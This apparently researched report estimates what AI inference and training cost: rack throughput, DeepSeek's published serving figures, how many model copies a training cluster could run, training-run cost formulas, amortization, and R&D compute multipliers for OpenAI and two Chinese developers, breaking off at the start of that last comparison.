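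Real racks do worse than this. Epoch AI adds speculative decoding, then compares its predictions with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, a model that appears to have the same architecture. In the best fit, processors reach 65% of their advertised speed and memory reaches 30%, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. This lowers the estimate from just over 600,000 tokens per second to 400,000. Before the correction, predicted speeds were five times the measured speeds on average, though the gap was smaller in the high-throughput runs. The largest of those runs used far less than a full rack, so 400,000 is still an extrapolation.

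Epoch AI requires at least 35 tokens per second for each user. At 35, a total of 400,000 tokens per second would support about 11,400 sessions. Their caches would take up 3.6 TB and fit easily.

Longer prompts change the result a lot. Epoch AI gives these results as totals for the 48,000 GB200 and GB300 (a faster version) racks that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Dividing the totals by 48,000 gives the average per rack. The last column assumes rent of $4 per GPU-hour, twice the H100 rate, or $288 per hour for the rack.

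| Tokens read and written per request | World total, output tokens per second | Average rack | Sessions per rack at 35 tokens per second | Cost per million output tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 417,000 | 11,900 | $0.19 |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 125,000 | 3,600 | $0.64 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 10,400 | 300 | $7.70 |

The same model on the same hardware costs 40 times as much per output token when the prompts are 16 times as long, partly because the rack has to process 128 input tokens for each one it generates. Attention also takes more arithmetic per token as the text gets longer.

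Moonshot charges $4 per million output tokens for K2.6, about 20 times the cost in the first row. Epoch AI guesses that Moonshot sells the model close to cost. That guess and the first row could both be right if Moonshot's customers send long prompts, or if its GPUs are older or often idle. The cheapest row is therefore a poor guide to what an actual service costs.

Applying the result to closed models takes more guesswork because their architectures are secret. Epoch AI infers only their rough sizes from prices. GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token as K2.6, so if half of GPT-5.5's price is profit, it is probably a good deal larger than K2.6.

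### One day of DeepSeek's service

DeepSeek published figures for 24 hours of its own service in February 2025, when it was running DeepSeek-V3 and R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture. The service used 1,814 H800s on average and 2,224 at peak. At $2 per GPU-hour, the day's usage cost $87,072.

Users sent 608 billion tokens and received 168 billion. The service therefore cost $0.52 per million output tokens, including the cost of processing prompts. Users got 20 to 22 tokens per second, slower than the 35 that Epoch AI requires. At 21 tokens per second, the day's output is equivalent to about 93,000 sessions running at once, or 51 per GPU.

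The account also shows that reading prompts made up 42% of the cost and writing answers the rest. A server of eight GPUs handled 73,700 tokens per second when reading and 14,800 when writing. At those rates, the day's prompts needed 95 servers and the answers needed 131, for a total close to the reported average of 227. Reading's share would have been higher without caching, which let DeepSeek reuse stored results from earlier requests for 56% of the input tokens.

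DeepSeek also calculated that the day's tokens would have brought in $562,027 at R1's prices, for a "cost profit margin" of 545%. That is profit as a percentage of cost; as a percentage of revenue, it would be 85%. DeepSeek actually earned less because its website and app were free, V3 was much cheaper than R1, and prices were discounted at night. The News International's *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential* puts the hypothetical revenue at just over $200 million a year.

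The cost figure is more informative, but it covers only GPU rent. It is also lower because DeepSeek can move idle servers to research at night. An operator that had to pay for the peak number of GPUs all day would have spent $106,752, or 23% more.

### How many copies the training cluster could run

Training takes three times as much compute per token as writing, so the compute that trained a model on some number of tokens could write three times as many. The size of the model cancels out, which leaves

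sessions = 3 × training tokens ÷ (training time in seconds × tokens per second per session).

The GPUs that trained a model on 15 trillion tokens over 100 days could then run about 520,000 sessions of it at once, each at 10 tokens per second. This generously assumes that the GPUs are as efficient at generating text as at training.

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used the same reasoning for GPT-4. He assumed that OpenAI had used 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 115 days and that generating each token takes 10^12 FLOP. The training hardware could then produce 3 million tokens per second, enough for 300,000 copies writing 10 tokens per second each. He also assumed that each new generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which gave 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. Only the extra data increases the number of copies, because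 larger models need proportionally more compute both to train and to run.

A 2024 LessWrong post on compute overhang, meaning hardware that is already waiting when the software arrives, starts from measured speed. It takes 2,000 tokens per second as an H100's output with Llama 3 70B and multiplies by the 24,000 GPUs in Meta's training cluster. At 30 tokens per second per session, the cluster could run 1.6 million sessions; at 40, it could run 1.2 million. (The post mixed up the two speeds until a commenter pointed it out.)

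The weakness of this estimate is that Meta did not build the cluster only for the 70-billion-parameter model. Training that model on 15 trillion tokens would take 24,000 H100s only about eight days at 40% utilization, and Meta was also training a 400-billion-parameter model at the time. If output falls in proportion to model size, the cluster could run between 210,000 and 280,000 sessions of the larger model, which better indicates what a developer could do with its best system.

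In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky estimates that the compute used to train a human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year each. He assumes that training takes 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second, a figure derived from estimates of the brain. Dividing the first by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of work. The result depends mainly on the training assumption. If 10^26 FLOP were enough to train the same system, as in the LessWrong exchange, that compute would run it for only about 32,000 years.

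Karnofsky's calculation is about an amount of compute, and whether the developer still has that compute after training depends on how it paid for it. A developer that owns its GPUs can use them for something else when training ends, but one that spent its whole budget renting them has to raise the money again. Karnofsky argues that a developer who could raise the money for a speculative project could raise at least as much for one that had worked, which seems right.

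Another LessWrong post from 2024 compares several ways of estimating the number of AGIs. One divides the computing speed implied by a 100-day training run by the speed that each AGI needs. For a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the largest that Epoch AI had thought possible before 2030, the developer's cluster would do 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP per second. If each AGI needs 10^15 FLOP per second, a common estimate for the brain, the cluster could run 23 million AGIs. Another method starts from 102 million H100-equivalents in 2030, each assumed to produce 2.56 tokens per second with a model 100 times larger than GPT-4. If each AGI runs at 10 tokens per second, that is enough for 26 million.

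The agreement between those two numbers is partly luck, and the post's final range is much wider, from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions. The average over all its methods and years is 2.8 billion, but it drops to 61 million without the ten highest and ten lowest values, so it isn't very informative.

All of these estimates need some exchange rate between tokens and people. Davidson's 10 tokens per second is deliberately high for one person's speech, writing and thought. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses 100 tokens per minute, which makes each session worth six times as many people. The post also allows for an AI that needs more tokens than a person to do the same job. One that needs 1,000 times as many would cut the number of human equivalents by 1,000. (The post's formula puts this factor in the wrong place, so that a less efficient AI would appear to increase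 the count.)

We can check these estimates against DeepSeek's account of its service, without a theoretical model of serving. According to its technical report, DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, slightly more than the service used on an average day. At 51 sessions per GPU, the training cluster could run about 100,000 sessions, each at 21 tokens per second. V3 isn't as capable as a person, but if it were, those sessions would amount to 220,000 human equivalents at Davidson's rate or 1.3 million at Aschenbrenner's.

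In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, expects that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run millions of instances of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He says this matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. At DeepSeek's rate, a million sessions take about 20,000 H800s, so a model ten times as demanding would take 200,000 H800s. Millions of instances are therefore plausible on a large enough cluster. The speed is harder to judge because measures of human speed differ. In spot checks in May 2026, Epoch AI found the leading closed models writing 30 to 60 tokens per second, which is 18 to 36 times human speed by Aschenbrenner's measure but only 3 to 6 times by Davidson's.

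The size of a training cluster may also be the wrong limit on the number of copies. One commenter argued that a company whose AI could do any remote job would outbid everyone else for rented GPUs until most of the world's compute was running AGIs. The post's reply was that long contracts would tie up much of that compute for a while. Epoch AI's totals suggest that the upper end might be high, since the GB200 and GB300 racks, about 40% of the world's AI computing power by FLOP per second, could run 2 billion sessions of K2.6 at 10 tokens per second with short prompts, or 50 million with the longest ones.

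### The memory that copies cannot share

A commenter on the compute-overhang post objected that it counted arithmetic but left out the KV cache, since each copy needs its own. The commenter assumed that AGI would take a model with 100 trillion parameters, about as many as the brain has connections, and that each session's cache would be 1% of the size of the weights. At 8 bits, the weights take 100 TB, which fits on 1,250 H100s. Each session adds 1 TB, so a million sessions need 12.5 million H100s, which the commenter rounded to 10 million.

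In that case each session would occupy 12.5 H100s and cost $25 an hour at the $2 rate, about as much as a human worker in a rich country. The developer could still build AGI, but it would not get a huge workforce for free when training finished.

The arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends on the 1% figure. For DeepSeek-V3, the cache for a conversation at the maximum length of 128,000 tokens takes up about 1.3% as much memory as the weights. But the average cache in DeepSeek's service held only 4,989 tokens, which takes up about 0.05%. The share can also fall as models grow, because a developer can add experts to a model without adding to its cache.

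One terabyte would hold about 14 million tokens in DeepSeek-V3's format. The same commenter estimates that people think at roughly 9 tokens per second, or 256,000 tokens in a working day. At that rate, 14 million tokens is about 11 weeks of full-time work. The objection is strong if an AGI must keep months of detailed experience in working memory to do its job. If it can work from notes, or learn by updating weights that all the copies share, the number of GPUs could be 10 or 100 times lower.

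The commenter also said that writing is slower than training or reading a prompt. GPUs handle many tokens at once in those two tasks, but when writing they have to re-read a session's cache for every token. Someone replied that writing was in practice only 3 to 10 times slower than reading. DeepSeek's ratio is 5, though its reading speed includes cached tokens; without them the ratio would be closer to 2. The slowdown is larger with long contexts, so a count of copies that assumes training efficiency is more likely to be several times too high than about right.

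### Cheaper tokens, more expensive tasks

Prices per token have fallen even as models have improved. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4o was 4 to 6 times cheaper at launch than GPT-4 had been, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was half the price of Claude 2. The newer models were also more capable, so the price of the older level of capability must have fallen at least as much. Customers can also pay less by accepting a model behind the frontier. In May 2026, K2.6 scored about as high on Epoch AI's index as GPT-5 had nine months earlier, and it sold for $4 per million output tokens, 7.5 times less than GPT-5.5 at $30.

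These are prices, not costs, so some of the difference could be profit. Still, today's prices would be a poor basis for budgeting to run today's level of capability in 2030.

The cost of a finished task can still rise, because newer systems do longer tasks and use far more tokens on them. For example, an agent might work in steps, writing 1,000 tokens at each step after rereading everything it has written so far. In 10 steps it writes 10,000 tokens and reads 45,000. In 100 steps it writes 100,000 and reads 4.95 million. At R1's prices in early 2025, $2.19 per million tokens written and $0.14 per million read from a stored cache, the short task costs about 3 cents and the long one 91 cents, or about 32 times as much for ten times as many steps. Without stored caches, reading would cost $0.55 per million tokens, and the long task would cost almost $3.

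So if the price per token fell tenfold while the typical task grew from 10 steps to 100, the task would still cost three times as much. The agent might do work the older model could not do at all, in which case the customer may be happy to pay.

Some companies already spend a lot on tokens. According to reports cited by Epoch AI, Apple lets some software engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day, which buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 plus the input it reads. If a person's thinking amounts to 256,000 tokens per working day, those output tokens equal about 20 working days of human thought. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million output tokens per employee per day.

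Epoch AI estimates that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as these companies do, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025 could supply 500 million per second with the longest prompts. Total token use at Google and across the industry has been growing about tenfold a year, while the chips' capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold. The comparison is loose because Google's traffic includes many short search summaries from small models. If demand is outgrowing capacity, Epoch AI expects tokens from the largest models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. An early AGI would probably be a large model working on long tasks, where capacity is shortest.

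## Costing the final training run

A developer pays to serve a model for as long as people use it, but pays for the final training run once. The standard estimate takes three steps:

training FLOP = 6 × active parameters × training tokens,

GPU-hours = training FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second that each GPU achieves × 3,600),

cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from 2026, is a convenient example because its developer published the inputs. It has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, according to Kili Technology, a data-labelling company. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The training compute is therefore 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion = 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. An H100's advertised speed on 16-bit numbers is about 990 trillion FLOP per second, so at 40% utilization it achieves 396 trillion. The run would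 take 6.8 million GPU-hours and cost $13.6 million at $2 an hour. Mistakenly using all 1.6 trillion parameters instead of the 49 billion used for each token would give $444 million.

DeepSeek's previous model, V3, can be used to check the method. It uses 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the same assumptions give 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and 2.3 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek's technical report lists 2.66 million H800-hours for pretraining, 16% more than the estimate. This error is small compared with the others in this kind of estimate.

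Estimates also assume different hourly prices. In the LessWrong exchange of December 2023, the commenter who disputed the $4.1 billion figure assumed $2 to $5 per H100-hour. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* uses $1.50 for 2026.

Gaming cards cost less than data-center GPUs, but they move data too slowly to train a frontier model efficiently. An Effective Altruism Forum post written when GPT-4 was the leading model lists an H100 at $24,000 and an RTX 4090 at $1,599, which makes the gaming card a fifth of the price per unit of advertised speed. But the RTX 4090 exchanges data with other chips at 64 GB per second, compared with 900 for the H100, and has less than a third of the memory. The post estimates that the GPUs training GPT-4 exchanged more data than the whole internet carried in 2022. At that volume, a cluster of gaming cards would spend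 most of its time moving data.

### Utilization and number precision

GPUs in a training run never reach their advertised speed because they lose time reading memory, exchanging results and recovering from failures. Most estimates of utilization, the share of the advertised speed that they achieve, fall between 30% and 50%. Percentages for the same run can differ widely depending on which of an H100's several advertised speeds is used.

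The LessWrong reply, for example, used 460 trillion FLOP per second as a realistic speed, which it put at about 25% of the quoted 2,000 trillion. The 2,000 trillion is Nvidia's figure for networks with many weights set to zero. The realistic speed is 46% of the 990 trillion figure for ordinary networks.

Precision has a similar effect. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic for V3 at 8 bits, and its GPU hours imply 343 trillion FLOP per second per GPU. That is 35% of the 16-bit peak speed but only 17% of the 8-bit peak, so comparing runs by the speed they achieved is safer than comparing them by percentage of peak.

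One disagreement behind the $4.1 billion figure was over how few bits training can use. The commenter who gave the figure, who works on software for running models, thought that training loses information below about 32 bits. He assumed TF32, a format that Nvidia's chips process at half the 16-bit speed. The other commenter pointed to experiments published in October 2023, in which language models with 1.5 billion parameters trained about as well with 6-bit numbers as with 32-bit ones. The first commenter accepted that the method should work at any scale, but noted that the chips would still need circuits for higher precision, which limits the saving. A year later, DeepSeek trained V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, mostly at 8 bits. Assuming TF32 therefore underestimated training speed by a factor of two or more.

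### Reinforcement learning

The token count in the formula normally covers only pre-training, in which the model learns to predict existing text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as maths problems or programming exercises, and training makes it more likely to use the approaches that score well. The model writes most of the text for this stage itself, and the published size of the training data doesn't include those tokens.

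With the same FLOP per token as before, the missing amount is roughly

active parameters × (2 × tokens written + 6 × tokens trained on).

If DeepSeek-V4-Pro generated 5 trillion tokens this way and was trained on all of them, that would add 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 20%. The cost would rise by more than 20%, because GPUs perform fewer operations per second when generating tokens than when training.

The omission hardly mattered for V3, because DeepSeek used only about 5,000 of the 2.79 million GPU-hours after it had pre-trained the model and extended it to longer texts. For Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released seven months later, reinforcement learning took as much compute as pre-training, according to TBPN Digest (2025), a summary of a technology talk show. If that is right, an estimate based on Grok 4's parameters and pre-training tokens would miss half the compute, even if both figures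 were exact. Few developers publish how much text their models generate during reinforcement learning, so for recent models this kind of estimate is only a lower limit.

### The $4.1 billion training run

The LessWrong commenter's arithmetic is correct. If 166,000 H100s each achieve 230 trillion FLOP per second for 30 days, they do 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and $4.1 billion divided by 166,000 is $24,700 each, a normal price for an H100 at the time. But $4.1 billion is the full purchase price of the GPUs, and the run uses them for only a month. Renting them for the run's 120 million GPU-hours at $2 an hour would cost $239 million, about a seventeenth as much.

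The 30-day deadline is also a choice. Taking a year over the same run would require 13,600 GPUs, which would cost $337 million to buy. The rental bill would be $239 million either way. A forecaster can therefore make the purchase price for the same run almost as large or as small as they like by changing the deadline.

As a purchase price, however, $4.1 billion is too low, because it leaves out the servers and network that the GPUs need. The commenter acknowledged this by writing "just GPUs". In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) multiply the price of a chip by 1.64 to get the cost of a complete server per chip, then by 1.23 to add the network that joins the servers. On that basis, the cluster would cost $8.3 billion.

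The other commenter, who objected to both the purchase and the deadline, estimated the speed from a projection by the company Mosaic that 512 H100s would take 11.6 days to complete a run of 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. That works out at just over 460 trillion FLOP per second for each GPU. From this, the commenter predicted that 15,000 H100s would need 150 days for 10^26 FLOP, at a cost of $300–700 million.

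Those dollar figures don't follow from the inputs. At 460 trillion FLOP per second, the run takes 168 days and 60 million GPU-hours, which costs $121–302 million at $2 to $5 an hour. The stated range would require about 145 million GPU-hours, or a speed of around 190 trillion FLOP per second. The commenter expected lower utilization on a larger cluster but didn't say how much lower, and it would have to fall by more than half to justify the range. The commenter also estimates that a run of 10^28 FLOP, on 650,000 H100s for a year, would cost $15–30 billion. That is close to the $11–28 billion calculated from the inputs.

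| Estimate for 10^26 FLOP | Trillion FLOP per second per GPU | Million GPU-hours | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original comment: buy the GPUs | 230 | 120 | $4.1 billion |
| Same run, rented at $2 an hour | 230 | 120 | $239 million |
| Reply, as stated | 460 | not given | $300–700 million |
| Reply, recalculated at $2–5 an hour | 460 | 60 | $121–302 million |
| MIT FutureTech, at $1.50 an hour | 396 | 70 | $105 million |

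The H100 time needed for 10^26 FLOP therefore costs between $100 million and $300 million. The original figure is 14 to 40 times higher, nearly all because it includes buying the chips.

### Rent, depreciation or the full price

Many frontier developers own their GPUs or rent them under private contracts, so no public hourly price applies to them. Cottier and colleagues estimate an amortized cost instead, meaning the value that the hardware loses during the run. They assume that hardware loses value at the rate at which newer chips improve, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. A cluster is then worth 72% of its price after one year and 52% after two. The cost of a run is approximately

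value of the cluster per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32,

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss at the moment the run begins.

For the LessWrong example, a new H100 with its share of the servers and network costs $49,800 and loses $1.83 of value per hour. Over 120 million hours, that comes to $219 million. Electricity would add $12–30 million at the power consumption and prices Epoch AI assumes for Grok 4. The total is within a few per cent of the $239 million cost of renting at $2 an hour.

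Across the frontier models that Cottier and colleagues studied, all from before 2024, estimates based on public cloud prices were about twice those based on amortized costs. Public prices include the cloud company's profit and leave out the discounts that large customers negotiate.

The gap between amortized cost and purchase price is much wider, and it narrows as the run gets longer. A 30-day run on new hardware uses up 2.6% of the hardware's value, so the purchase price is 38 times the cost of the run. For a 90-day run, the ratio is 13. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's amortized hardware and energy cost $40 million, while buying the hardware cost $800 million.

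The Effective Altruism Forum post defends using the full price. It puts the rental cost of GPT-4's final run at about $60 million but says that GPT-4 cost half a billion dollars, because rates that low require a commitment far longer than the training. Such a contract covers most of the hardware's useful life, so the post describes it as closer to a mortgage than a rental. The post also cites leaked figures showing that OpenAI expected to spend $416 million on computing and data in 2022, the year it trained GPT-4.

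Charging the full price of the GPUs to a single training run helps show who can afford to enter the business. A start-up that needs 20,000 GPUs for three months may have to sign a three-year contract, and it still owes the money if the model fails. But an established developer will use the GPUs for its next model or to serve customers, and charging the full price to each of those projects too would count the same hardware several times.

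### Costs on record

The compute and cost figures in the table below come from Epoch AI's list of large training runs, except those for DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI's costs are amortized and in 2023 dollars. DeepSeek-V3's cost is DeepSeek's count of GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, and its compute comes from the formula.

| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Cost | Cost per 10^25 FLOP |
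| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | $2 million | $65 million |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $40 million | $19 million |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | $30 million | $6 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | $50 million | $13 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $5.6 million | $17 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | $500 million | $10 million |

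The last column shows that DeepSeek-V3 cost about as much per FLOP as GPT-4, and more than Llama 3.1 or Grok 4. Its total cost was low because it used less than a sixth of GPT-4's compute.

The $5.6 million covers only 2.79 million H800-hours, though people have often quoted it as the cost of developing the model. DeepSeek's technical report says that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes staff costs and the price of the 2,048 GPUs, which would be $51 million at the H100's $24,700 each, before servers and networking. The other figures in the table have the same limits, and none includes the smaller experiments that come before a final run, which Epoch AI says developers often call "derisking runs".

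Gemini 1.0 Ultra looks cheap for a different reason. Google trained it on TPUs, which it doesn't sell, so there is no price to amortize. For the TPU v4, Cottier and colleagues estimated a manufacturing cost of $2,203 per chip and a price of $12,119 for an equivalent GPU, and took the geometric mean, $5,176. Using the low or high estimate instead would divide or multiply the hardware part of the cost by about 2.3. Google's real costs may well be lower than its competitors', but the table is weak evidence for that.

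For Grok 4, Epoch AI starts from 246 million H100-hours. Renting them at $1.90 to $2.20 an hour gives a median of $490 million, which the list rounds to $500 million. Adding depreciation and electricity instead also gives $490 million. To estimate electricity use, Epoch AI takes 700 watts per GPU, roughly doubles it for other equipment, adds 20% for cooling and power conversion, and assumes that the average draw is three quarters of the maximum. The total is 310 gigawatt-hours, which costs $25–62 million at $0.08 to $0.20 per kilowatt-hour.

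Both methods use the same estimate of 246 million GPU-hours, so their agreement is only limited evidence that the cost is right. Epoch AI derived that estimate from known details of Grok 3 and assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up, and it warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. Doing 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 246 million GPU-hours would also require 565 trillion FLOP per second per GPU, or 57% of the maximum 16-bit speed. That is higher than for any other run discussed here, and surprising if half the work was reinforcement learning. xAI may have used 8-bit numbers for part of the run. If the FLOP figure is right and the GPUs achieved 40% of their maximum 16-bit speed, the run took 350 million GPU-hours and cost about $700 million.

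### How fast the cost is growing

In January 2023, Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* found that the cost of final training runs grew about threefold a year (0.49 orders of magnitude) between 2009 and 2022. It estimated costs for 124 notable systems by dividing each one's training compute by the FLOP that a dollar of GPUs could deliver, assuming 35% utilization and two years of use before replacement. For 25 large systems since late 2015, costs grew only 1.6-fold a year (0.2 orders of magnitude). A few very expensive projects early in that sample, such as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, made later growth look slow.

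At the faster rate, the most expensive run would pass $233 billion, about 1% of US GDP, in 2032. The best-guess forecast used the slower rate and put this in 2040, even though it started from a much higher cost. Its starting cost, $380 million for the most expensive run of 2025, turned out to be close to the estimate for Grok 4.

Epoch AI now marks that work as superseded by the paper from Cottier and colleagues, which defines the frontier better. The paper includes a model only if its training compute was among the ten highest when it was released. For the 41 models that qualified, amortized cost grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimating cost from cloud prices gave 2.5-fold growth, so the growth rate depends much less on the method than the cost of any single model does. Excluding models trained on TPUs raised the growth rate to about threefold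 a year.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on November 5, 2026, now gives a higher growth rate for training costs, 3.5-fold a year, without a range. Epoch AI's list of training runs still gives 2.4-fold. The newer rate is consistent with two other figures on the dashboard. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023, which together imply that costs grew about 3.4-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.49). The older rate covers a longer period and more kinds of AI, including game-playing systems and image models. Between GPT-4 and Grok 4, the cost in Epoch AI's list rose threefold a year, which is between the two rates.

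Over five years, growth of 2.4-fold a year multiplies the cost by 80, and growth of 3.5-fold a year multiplies it by 525. The assumed growth rate therefore affects a long forecast more than most details of utilization and hourly price.

These rates apply to the largest run of each year, while the price of a fixed amount of compute has been falling. MIT FutureTech estimates that 10^26 FLOP would have cost $12 billion in 2012 on Titan, then the world's largest supercomputer, compared with $105 million in 2026, a fall of about 1.4-fold a year. If a fixed amount of compute is enough for a given system, the price of that compute should drop even as the industry's largest training bills rise.

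### The closed models of 2026

No public estimate of the final training cost of the flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in 2026 starts from known compute or GPU-hours, because the companies don't publish either number. In the middle of 2026, Epoch AI still described Grok 4 as the largest known training run, and in December its list of costs still stopped at that model. Larger runs have very probably taken place, but nobody outside the companies that ran them has the figures needed to estimate their cost.

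MIT FutureTech's $105 million is nominally the cost of training Claude Opus, but it is based on 10^26 FLOP, a round number for today's frontier models. That works well for the article's comparison of hardware across eight decades, but Anthropic's actual cost could easily be ten times higher.

Executives give much higher figures. Jeetu Patel, president of the networking company Cisco, says training a frontier model costs $3–5 billion, according to a Chinese financial news item, 华尔街见闻's *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*. The item doesn't explain how he got that figure, and Cisco doesn't train frontier models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2024 that developers would spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year, but the most expensive 2024 run on Epoch AI's list cost $50 million. Some runs are missing from the list, but executives may also be counting more than the final run. The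 Effective Altruism Forum post mentions a report that Anthropic told investors its next model would cost a billion dollars to train, using about as much compute as GPT-4. Renting that much compute cost about $60 million, so most of the billion must have been for something else, such as hardware that Anthropic would keep or research before the run.

Company accounts put an upper limit on what a training run could have cost. Based on figures from Tom's Hardware, Anthropic spent between $5.9 billion and $6.6 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. A single $5 billion run would have left only $0.9 billion to $1.6 billion for everything else, unless Anthropic paid for part of the run in 2025.

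The other option is to extrapolate from Grok 4. If the cost of the largest run grew 2.4-fold a year from Grok 4's estimated $490 million in July 2025, it would reach $1.8 billion by the end of 2026. At 3.5-fold a year, it would reach $3.2 billion. Both figures are below Anthropic's limit, and the higher one is consistent with the lower end of Patel's range. They are still guesses about undisclosed runs, and the Grok 4 estimate they depend on could be off by hundreds of millions of dollars.

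## Costing the experiments around the final run

The training costs given so far leave out the experiments and failures that came before each final run. The search multiplier, which is the ratio of all research and development (R&D) compute to the compute used in final runs, accounts for them. Companies that disclose their R&D compute give it in dollars, so the published estimates of the multiplier divide total spending on R&D compute by spending on final runs.

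### What the extra compute pays for

In most experiments, developers train a smaller version of the planned model. A trial with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the tokens takes a hundredth of the final run's compute, so 300 such trials would bring the multiplier to 4. Developers use these trials to compare designs and data, and to tune settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. A change that helps a small model may not help a large one, so developers retest promising changes at larger sizes. A trial with half the parameters and half the tokens takes as much compute as 25 of the small ones.

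Large runs can also fail, either because training becomes unstable partway through or because the finished model isn't good enough to release. If a developer abandons three full-size runs halfway, those runs add 1.5 to the multiplier.

Another cost is synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another. If both models are the same size and the developer keeps one of every three tokens generated, writing the data takes as much compute as training on it. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, also requires its own trials of different tasks and scoring methods.

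A researcher who keeps 2,000 GPUs busy with experiments all year uses $35 million of compute at $2 per GPU-hour. About 140 such researchers would use $5 billion a year.

### OpenAI in 2024

That is also roughly what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024, according to a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI. The analysis relies on press reports of documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024. The documents put compute at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving models and $1 billion for research. The research figure was amortized over "multiple years", so it includes only part of the research bill. Epoch AI assumed a two-year period, which makes the full bill $2 billion, and added this to the $3 billion for training because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research.

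The total would be $4 billion if OpenAI had charged the whole research bill to 2024, and $6 billion if it had spread the bill over three years. The documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of the year. Still, OpenAI had about $3.7 billion in revenue and large losses, so it must have spent well over $4 billion overall, probably most of it on compute.

To estimate the cost of final runs, Epoch AI looked at models that OpenAI released or announced between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, since a model usually comes out some months after its training. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the cost. Epoch AI had better evidence about GPT-4.5's hardware than about its FLOP, including satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. It assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Multiplying the geometric midpoints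 of these ranges gives 185 million GPU-hours and a cost of about $390 million.

Epoch AI estimated the cost of the other models from their training compute. It estimated that training GPT-4o took between 1 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost $14–70 million at 40% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour. For Sora Turbo, a video model, it estimated between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. It assumed that the extra training for the o-series reasoning models took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the models they were built on.

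The final runs total about $480 million, or 9.6% of the $5 billion, which gives a multiplier of about 10. GPT-4.5 makes up around four fifths of the $480 million, so the result depends heavily on the estimate for that one model. With all three of its inputs at the low end, GPT-4.5 would cost $130 million and the multiplier would be 23. With all three at the high end, it would cost $1.2 billion and the multiplier would be 4. Neither extreme is likely, since it would take three separate errors in the same direction.

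### Why the training budget was larger than any run

A $3 billion training bill covers more than the final run of a single model. At $2 an hour per GPU, it would pay for about 340,000 H100s for six months. No known training system was that large in 2024, and the first systems with 100,000 H100s appeared only late in the year. Even the highest cost estimate for GPT-4.5 is well under half of $3 billion.

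A more typical frontier run at the start of 2024 might have used 20,000 H100s for four months. It would have cost about $120 million and delivered 8 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. OpenAI could have paid for 25 such runs with $3 billion, but it released far fewer than 25 models of that size. Most of the money must therefore have gone to smaller experiments and unreleased models, many of which could run on clusters too small to train a frontier model.

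### Two Chinese developers

The estimate for OpenAI covers one company in one year and depends on leaked figures. Better evidence came in January 2026, when two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and disclosed what they had spent on R&D compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares that spending with the cost of the models each company released.

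They allowed one quarter between spending and release, so they matched MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with its models released in 2025, and Z.ai's spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with its models released between October 2024 and September 2025. When a company released both a base model and a refined version of it, they counted the base model's training only once.

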